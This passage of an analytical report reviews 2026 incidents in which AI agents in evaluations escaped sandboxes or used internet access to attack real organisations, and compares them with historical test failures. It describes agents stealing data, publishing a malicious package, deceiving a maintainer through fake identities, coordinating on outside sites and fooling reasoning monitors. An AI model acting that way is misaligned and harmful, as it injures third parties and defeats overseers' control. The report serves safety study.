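After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public models. With these in place, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But in tens of thousands of runs, a few agents might still try, and one success could be enough if others can learn from it.

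OpenAI also estimates that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It improved those monitors with the incident in mind, so they may do less well on the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody stops the run, and the staff who investigated on 27 June did not stop it. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and told responders to pause a run after a severe alert unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

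Critics asked for more detail about what had happened and why OpenAI had been slow to notice. Within days of the first announcement, AI executives demanded details of how the models had reasoned, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. After the August report, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, called OpenAI's monitoring inadequate and noted that the company's report left out the instructions it gave the agents.

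Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, so a prompt inviting them to win by any means is unlikely to explain what they did. The finding about motives also corrects OpenAI's July account that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers.

In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent a letter criticising OpenAI over reports that it had restricted independent auditing. The company did limit what the outside investigators could examine, but it also invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The restriction matters most for questions about OpenAI's own decisions, such as why the run continued after 27 June, because nobody independent has published an answer. Investigators with legal powers may learn more, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI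 a subpoena in August.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, took a more pessimistic view than OpenAI. Globaia quotes her as writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a personal impression that is hard to test. Most of the agents on the board, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, apparently because something outside their control ended their runs. The investigators could not find out what it was, so it is unclear how far the agents would otherwise have gone.

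### The later disclosures

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described a separate escape on 20 July, the day before it accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, in which an unreleased model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A week later, OpenAI said that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other evaluations had used a few more.

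In early September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed a case that OpenAI had kept private. They had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to keep communicating.

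The posts stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers concluded OpenAI employees had probably found out and shut the agents down. If the researchers were right, people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion that agents were using outside websites as message boards. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

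OpenAI published the first six reports under those rules on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved unreleased models in training and evaluation, and included agents that hid errors, misused credentials or communicated between environments, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

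In early October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would disclose more cases but that none were as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). Ten days later, the company disclosed four more. It rated two of the new incidents "critical", though it had taken months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

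#### The Australian Medicare breach

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it turned to the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

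The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so the breach arose in OpenAI's own work on its models. It is unclear whether the run was a test or part of training. The task was ordinary research, so the run was apparently not a test of hacking. Restricting only the runs that developers label as cyber evaluations might not have prevented the breach.

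OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but waited until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff first saw the message a day and a half later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Three other government systems may also have been compromised, according to Hollingworth (2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

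## Evaluations with the internet open: Anthropic's partner and the UK AI Security Institute, 2026

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw before they could attack Hugging Face. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, two more organisations reported that AI agents had attacked real people or companies during cyber evaluations. These agents did not need to break out, because their test environments were already connected to the internet. Anthropic and its testing partner did not know about the connection, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had provided it on purpose.

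### A connection nobody had checked

Irregular, a security company, builds capture-the-flag exercises for AI developers and helps to run them. Its exercises for Anthropic were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and the Claude models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the tests had run without their isolation controls configured and that Irregular corrected this the same day. The correction came late, since the error had affected tests as early as January.

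The safety of everyone outside the evaluations depended on the claim that the agents were offline. This claim was easy to check, and Anthropic later listed checking every route to the internet before the evaluations began as one of the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

The false claim also made an attack more likely. Such exercises often contain realistic fake companies, so an agent told it is offline has some reason to treat any company it finds as part of the exercise. The prompts did not say which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

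### The four incidents

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, involving seven runs and four models. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
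| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in impact. In July it reported that the model had extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the affected company's data. In a longer assessment published in September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

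Mythos 5, a restricted model, caused the incident whose reach was hardest to predict. It uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software, under a name it predicted its fictional target would install. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the scanner leaked credentials that gave the model access to the company's live database. Mythos 5 had no prior information about this company. The reach of a public package is harder to predict than that of a server break-in, where the agent chooses the server, because anyone might install the package.

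Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that run new packages in isolation to inspect them. If so, the consequences were mild largely because PyPI's security systems removed the package before many other people could install it.

Mythos 5 settled on its plan by about its 70th action and published the package at around its 1,400th. In between, it mostly tried to register the accounts it needed, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Somebody watching the run would have had plenty of time to see that something was wrong and intervene before an outsider was affected.

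### The look-back

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion two days earlier. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found three incidents by the next. The search then grew in stages:

| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 evaluation runs | three incidents |
| August | a set of runs that the July search had missed | a fourth incident, from January 2026 |
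| By September | about 481 million transcripts | the same four, and no others as severe |

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to review. The fourth incident therefore came to light partly because Anthropic had agreed to an outside review.

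The September search covered far more than cyber evaluations, including training environments and logs of agents working under other agents. An automated filter looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the filter flagged.

This search found all four known incidents again, which suggests that it works on cases of this kind. But Anthropic already knew about those four when it broadened the search, so they were not a blind test. The search may also have missed milder incidents. Four divided by 481 million is not a failure rate, because many of the transcripts came from work unrelated to hacking.

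Even so, Anthropic could search much more thoroughly than the Army could at Dugway, where most of the anthrax lots were gone. A developer that keeps its transcripts can search them again whenever it learns of a new kind of failure.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Many of these were presumably far less serious than the four intrusions.

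### Other developers that used the same partner

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes that case. The prompt said there was no internet access, but the environment was online by mistake, and the fictional target had the same name as a real web domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, and the two developers may have used the same exercise.

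Meta made its own disclosure on 5 August, Reuters reported in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had reached the internet because of an error by the company's evaluation partner, and then exploited another organisation's security flaw, according to Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026). That partner was reportedly Irregular too (Ofonagoro, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, 2026).

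Developers hire outside evaluators partly to get an independent view of a model. Here, several developers' safety depended on the same evaluator, Irregular, and one mistake there left their agents connected to the internet. Sharing an evaluator did help with the later review, because Irregular could warn its other customers within days of Anthropic finding the error.

### Why Anthropic revised its explanation

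In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software and environment around the model.) It argued that the models had sincerely believed that real systems were part of the exercise, arguably with good reason, since Anthropic had told them they were offline. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real.

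A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The second was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic set out the evidence in September.

#### What Mythos 5 could recognise

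Anthropic's July explanation relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. The reasoning presented the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged, although the year was 2026. When security scanners began to install the model's package, the reasoning described the scanners as scripted actors.

To test whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on a real system, researchers showed each piece of evidence it had received, without the rest of the run, to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of these items to be signs of a real system, so the model was evidently able to recognize them, but during the run it had clearly done so in only about 1% of its actions.

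The researchers also restarted the run from chosen points with altered evidence. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on acting outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

This result is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt, it should have attacked less often once it began to doubt that.

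When Mythos 5 was told bluntly that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet, it did not publish the package by its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Reminders of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when they were the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after it had taken three more steps.

#### The other models

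The July run in which the internal research model stopped its attack also became less encouraging. When researchers replayed the run, the model continued the attack in most versions, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach the company. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas Mythos 5 was harder to influence. A clear statement of scope might therefore have protected the company from Opus 4.7.

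#### How far to trust the revision

Anthropic conceded that in July it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Its later methods also have weaknesses, since the models' answers changed with the wording of the questions, other AI models classified most of the results, and the tests used simulated replies instead of the real internet. Anthropic was also studying its own product, but self-interest is unlikely to explain the revision, which makes its models look worse. METR has a separate agreement to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

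Even with the new explanation, Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The configuration error made the harm possible, and the models' behaviour determined how much occurred.

Biased reasoning can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that accepts the agent's account of its situation is not an independent safeguard. Monitors that block actions during the run caught the behaviour reliably. The hacking filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but evaluators had switched such filters off for the tests.

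### Internet access by design at the UK institute

On 25 July AISI began comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with one it already used. It ran seven models 122 times in all and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work much as a human attacker would.

AISI kept the agents in virtual machines that separated them from its own systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break through it, but no comparable barrier protected anyone else. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the absence of network sandboxing surprised him most about the incident, and that given this and the disabled filters, the attacks themselves were "entirely unsurprising" (Willison (2026)).

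According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents should attack and named several systems that were off limits. It did not specify what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet.

#### The attack on a software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a software project that it wrongly connected with the task. It submitted malicious code to the project. It also created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, and sent messages and files to real people under false names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, Mythos 5 denied it. It then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer, and timed that post so it would not look coordinated. The maintainer rejected the code.

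AISI said it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The agent used deception to complete the exercise, though nobody had told it to.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led agents to believe that the exercise could not be solved within its limits. This may have pushed them to look elsewhere, much as OpenAI's agents did when they faced impossible tasks. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

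#### The same mistake without the same excuse

In AISI's evaluation, as in Irregular's exercise, Mythos 5's reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. AISI gave the agent internet access by design, so this mistake can happen without a false statement that the agent is offline.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary to keep working. The summaries from this run described real people as "personas", so the error carried over into later stages. The researchers corrected that language, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise, and restarted the run in a simulation.

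Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays that included 16 such facts, although it usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. When asked, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in 90% of its answers, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. The researchers suspect that training had favoured models whose conclusions help them finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

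These experiments, from a different organisation and a different incident, support Anthropic's revised view. They are not fully independent evidence, because the two groups shared and discussed their findings and both relied heavily on the model's written reasoning.

#### A judgement that went out of date

When models were less capable, AISI decided that the benefits of internet access outweighed the risk. It admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

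The original decision may have been reasonable. An agent that can barely carry out an attack in a simulated network is unlikely to sustain a campaign against an outsider for more than a day, so the earlier models' lack of skill worked as a barrier. AISI also relied on the models' safety training, and had not thought it clearly necessary to tell them to leave outsiders alone. As the models improved, lack of skill no longer held them back, and their safety training proved too weak.

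Testing the connection can reveal a configuration error, but it would not have revealed AISI's mistake, because the connection was working as planned. AISI could have found the mistake only by checking, for each new model, whether its earlier reasoning still applied. Its own sandboxing guidance already recommended fitting the sandbox to the evaluation, and AISI says it used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

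### How often the models went out of bounds

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol committed the other two in a single run. The remaining nine runs must therefore have been Mythos 5's, which gives these rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
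| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The ranges are wide because there were few runs. The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably real, because if they were equally likely to go out of bounds, GPT-5.6 Sol would have no more than one of the ten affected runs only about 2% of the time.

Both calculations treat the runs as independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents used what it had left. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two unsanctioned actions also involved a GitHub credential that another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public. GPT-5.6 Sol might have taken fewer unsanctioned actions if it had been tested on its own.

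Runs are a better measure than actions here, since most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

Järviniemi and colleagues later tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each of which began after earlier attempts at a hacking task had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, the same ranking as in the incident. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 32%, but its result is harder to interpret because it usually stated that its surroundings were fake.

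When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in these tests, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as failing to register an account. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the stated reason was mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. A low attack rate is more reassuring for GPT-5.6 Sol, because practical obstacles can disappear when a model improves or the task changes.

Anthropic's later models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. They were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become safer or only better at recognising the test.

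### How the evaluators found out

AISI learned of its incident on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour.

The response was fast, but the hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned activity had started up to three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and its general security monitoring detected only a side effect of the attack. Detection also depended on luck when OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own network.

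Anthropic received no alert, and nothing in Irregular's exercises exposed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. Finding the January incident took about seven months, and the search might have started much later without OpenAI's disclosure.

This happened despite a broader security effort at Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and it had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But it acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Both organisations had protected their own systems from the agents more carefully than they had protected outside systems.

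### What limited the harm

Outsiders provided most of the protection. PyPI removed the malicious package, and a maintainer rejected the malicious code. At least one member of the public ran the code from AISI's incident, but did so in an isolated environment because they suspected it was malicious. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

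These defences worked because they did not depend on what the evaluators believed about their tests. The maintainer only had to read the code and refuse it, without knowing whether an AI agent had internet access or thought he was simulated. But the evaluators had not arranged these defences and could not count on them. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had weaker defences and lost data.

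## Which errors recur, and where the comparison with AI breaks down

The table lists eleven tests whose effects went further than their designers expected.

| Test | What the designers assumed | What failed | Earlier warning | Who noticed first | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Fallout would matter little | Source: the cloud rose higher than predicted | Physicists' warnings in 1940 and June 1945 | The project's monitoring team | Same day |
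| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Debris from the stratosphere would land too late to matter | Source: a wider cloud with coarser debris | Ivy Mike's missing debris | People on the atolls | 5 hours (commanders: 14) |
| Starfish Prime, 1962 | The new radiation belt would be weak and brief | Pathway: electrons spread further and stayed longer | Astronomers' objections in May | Satellite operators | Days to weeks |
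| Baneberry, 1970 | The rock would seal in the gas | Barrier: weak clay near a fault | The hole kept crumbling | Test staff | 3.5 minutes |
| Gruinard, 1942 | Spores leaving the island would fall into the sea | Pathway: a drifting carcass | None known | People on the mainland | Within months |
| Wardang, 1995 | Fences, insecticide and sea would hold the virus | Barrier: probably the insect controls | A leak inside the enclosure in July | Trial staff | 5 days |
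| CDC anthrax, 2014 | A chemical treatment had killed every spore | Barrier: the treatment | Live anthrax in "dead" samples in 2006 | A colleague clearing plates | A week |
| Dugway anthrax, 2004–2015 | Radiation had killed every spore | Barrier: the treatment | A live shipment in 2007 | A private company | Up to 11 years |
| OpenAI, 2026 | The package service was safe and agents worked alone | Barrier: the sandbox | Internet access in May, an alert in June | Hugging Face | Within 5 days (OpenAI: 9) |
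| Anthropic and Irregular, 2026 | The agents were offline | Barrier: nobody had configured the isolation | None reported | Anthropic, in a look-back | Up to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Agents with internet access would leave outsiders alone | Source: a more capable model | OpenAI's announcement four days earlier | AISI's security monitoring | Up to 3 days |

The table omits the smallpox outbreak at Aralsk because nobody knows whether a weapons test caused it. It also omits Meta's incident, which would largely repeat the Anthropic row because both companies blamed their evaluation partners.

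Detection was fastest at Baneberry, where staff were watching the ground above the bomb, and slowest at Dugway, where a certificate gave recipients a reason not to check. Luck also played a part at CDC and OpenAI.

### Testing six possible errors

Almost any accident will fit at least one of six broad categories of error, so the accidents that fit none are often more informative.

Starfish Prime is the clearest case of a best estimate used as a bound. Castle Bravo is a weaker example than its reputation suggests, because the planners' rules already required them to protect people against the maximum yield. Their limit failed mainly because they were wrong about the cloud. Staff at CDC, Dugway and Irregular believed that no spores were alive or that no machine was online, and were not working from an estimate. A wider margin can't correct a belief like this, but Ord and colleagues' formula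 for flawed arguments does apply to it.

Some planners left out a mechanism. Castle Bravo's forecasters ignored coarse debris falling from the head of the cloud, Starfish Prime's reviewers did not expect jets of debris to cross the magnetic field, and OpenAI did not plan for agents that pooled their discoveries. Other planners missed or underrated mechanisms that scientists had already described. Four years before the Wardang trial, German researchers had published evidence that flies could carry the rabbit virus. A 2012 paper had reported that CDC's treatment did not sterilise anthrax, and CDC's staff could have found the paper with a better literature search.

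Weaker tests misled planners in both the older programmes and the AI cases. Starfish Prime's reviewers relied on much smaller bombs, CDC's staff on a bacterium that forms no spores, and AISI on its experience with less capable models. OpenAI had similar evidence, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that a weakness in its sandbox was not new and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. A newer model, built for long tasks, spent about an hour finding a way out so that it could post to GitHub, although it had been told to post its results only to Slack.

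Baneberry does not fit this pattern. Some larger explosions in similar ground had stayed contained, and all three drill-hole tests that failed after it had yields below 20 kilotons. Starting with weak tests and gradually increasing their strength is useful only if the danger comes from the strength of the test.

A failure to check the barrier best explains the Anthropic incidents. Anthropic now wants staff to verify the isolation before every evaluation, which would probably have caught the error. The same check would not have caught the other two AI failures, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and AISI's internet connection was working as planned. In most of the barrier failures, somebody had checked the barrier, but with a test that could miss the fault or that detected it too late. Dugway's staff tested every lot of anthrax, and Wardang's staff kept healthy rabbits to detect leaks.

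People also tended to treat a warning as a local fault. After the 2006 incident, CDC's laboratory tightened its procedures only for DNA samples. Staff at Wardang blamed a raven, and OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found in its package service and resumed testing. Another early sign at OpenAI was that agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before the July intrusion. On 13 May an agent in training used a login token that someone had left exposed online to look for a file at Hugging Face, and on 26 May agents in a separate piece of research used such tokens to create a repository there. It is unclear whether anyone noticed this activity at the time, and OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the intrusion.

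Hindsight makes this error look more common than it was. Crews at the Nevada Test Site had trouble with other crumbling holes, and incident reports rarely cover warnings that came to nothing. Castle Bravo's planners made almost the opposite mistake when they drew a general conclusion from one ambiguous result, Ivy Mike's missing debris.

First counts of the damage were usually too low. The reported reach of the Dugway shipments grew from "several states" to 194 laboratories, and Anthropic's count of its incidents rose from three to four. On 5 August, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described Meta's case as the third in recent weeks, apparently counting each company once. By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian Medicare site, and Anthropic had not yet found its January incident.

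The CDC's count of exposed staff fell because it began as an upper limit, while the other counts rose because they began with only what had been found so far. Starting with an upper limit alarms some people unnecessarily, but it avoids leaving exposed people without warning, as a low first count does.

### Overconfidence beyond these cases

Studies of measurements and forecasts are more useful than the eleven accidents for estimating how often experts set their limits too tightly, because researchers can compare each stated range with a better value found later. The accidents can't show how often this happens.

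In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked whether scientists had underestimated their errors when measuring physical constants such as the speed of light. Scientists usually report the likely size of their error as a standard deviation. Henrion and Fischhoff counted a new result as a surprise if it differed from an older one by more than 2.3 times the older experiment's standard deviation. If the errors had followed a bell curve, about 2% of new results would have been surprises, but they found more than that. Judgements made without measurements are often worse. When experts or members of the public give a range that they are 98% sure contains the answer, the answer typically lies outside it 20% to 45% of the time.

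Large errors are the main problem. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Differences of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times as common as the bell curve predicts, or about one in 17 instead of one in 1.7 million. Researchers generally estimated their typical errors well but underestimated the chance of a very large one, which is the chance a safety limit depends on.

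Shlyakhter (1994) found similar overconfidence in projections of population and energy use and suggested using past errors to correct new forecasts. He described the chance of large errors with an exponential curve, which falls more slowly than the bell curve, so a safety margin may have to be much wider. The table shows how far out a limit has to be if the chance of an error greater than *x* standard deviations is e⁻ˣ. This curve is only an example, whereas Shlyakhter took the steepness of his from data.

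| Acceptable chance that the limit fails | Bell curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.6 standard deviations | 4.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.9 | 13.8 |

The stricter the requirement, the more the bell curve understates the margin.

Incentives to be accurate do not seem to eliminate overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examined more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials had strong incentives to get their estimates right, but Friedman found them "overwhelmingly overconfident". He thought this overconfidence could be reduced.

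These studies concern ordinary error ranges and forecasts, not limits set with a deliberate safety margin. The physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the air deliberately assumed nitrogen was far more reactive than anything they had measured, and their bound held. After Baneberry, Nevada's reviewers had a failure rate of about 2%, helped by hundreds of tests in similar ground. AI evaluators can't easily copy either approach. They don't know the most a new model can do, so they have no obvious worst case to put into a calculation, and the models keep changing.

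### What a clean record shows

The nonprofit evaluator METR said on 31 August 2026 that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). The strength of such a result depends on the number of runs.

Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of a failure, and no run affects another. The chance of *n* clean runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

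(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. After 50 operations without a given complication, its true rate could be as high as 6%. An evaluator who wants to show that fewer than one run in a million fails needs about three million clean runs.

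The rule also assumes that a search would find every failure. If it finds only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. This matters for an initial scan, since Anthropic's first search missed some relevant runs.

#### Stronger models and communicating runs

The formula applies only to the models that were in the runs. In AISI's exercise, five models went through 44 runs without an unsanctioned action, which puts the upper limit on their rate of such actions at 3/44, or about 7%. Mythos 5, which was not one of the five, went out of bounds in 21% of its runs at the same exercise. That result does not invalidate the limit for the five models.

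A change of task can have the same effect. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, so any clean results from its other tests came from dissimilar runs.

Communication between agents also undermines the calculation. Suppose 3,000 runs finish without an escape. If the runs are independent, the upper limit on the escape rate is one in 1,000. But if they form 30 groups of 100 whose members share everything they learn, the evaluator has only 30 independent trials, and the limit for each group is about 10%. A single discovery could let all 100 agents in a group escape. It would make little sense to count the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face together as 700 separate failures.

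Runs can also fail together without communicating. When Irregular left its isolation controls unconfigured, the same mistake exposed many runs.

#### When caution misleads

An upper limit can lead to a bad decision if someone treats it as the actual risk. Suppose agents have escaped from an old sandbox 3 times in 3,000 runs, while a new sandbox with fewer connections has had no escapes in 30 runs. The old one has an observed failure rate of 0.1%, and the new one has an upper limit of 10%. An evaluator who compared these numbers would keep the old sandbox, even though the new one looks worse only because it has had fewer runs.

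Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious limits may backfire in this way. They recommend combining the clean record with everything else known, and being "candid" rather than "conservative". For a sandbox, this would include whether it has any outside connection and how skilled the model is. This advice is sensible, but it again relies on expert judgement, which the overconfidence studies give good reason to distrust. The safest use of other information is to rule things out, for instance by confirming that a cable is unplugged.

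### Failures as a share of all tests

The tests in the table were chosen because they failed, so one could object that they are weak evidence about dangerous tests in general. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and only four appear in the table. That share, about 0.4%, understates the failure rate because the table leaves out many smaller leaks. The post-Baneberry record is a better guide, with four containment failures in more than 200 tests.

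For AI, the failure rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. It was one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review and one in 12 at AISI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made up between 1% and 4% of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. None of these figures supports the claim that dangerous tests usually fail.

The objection also weakens claims about causes. IST found that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents shared three conditions: some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. But all 122 of AISI's runs took place under those conditions, and 112 involved no unsanctioned action. The conditions made the incidents possible but didn't determine which runs would go wrong. To learn whether ignored warnings or unchecked barriers make failure more likely, investigators would also need to look for them in tests that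 went well, which they rarely do.

A single escape refutes a claim that escape is impossible, however the cases were selected. Low failure rates can also be misleading when the number of runs is very large. At a dozen tests a year and a 2% failure rate, Nevada would have a containment failure about once every four years on average. Anthropic's rate was more than 400 times lower, but its first review still found six runs in which a model had broken into real systems. The consequences were very different, as the nuclear failures exposed people to radiation, while the published accounts of the AI incidents describe no physical injuries.

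The number of known AI failures is also a minimum. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim, because it is an AI company and used AI to defend itself. Organisations with weaker defences may be less likely to discover a break-in and report it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

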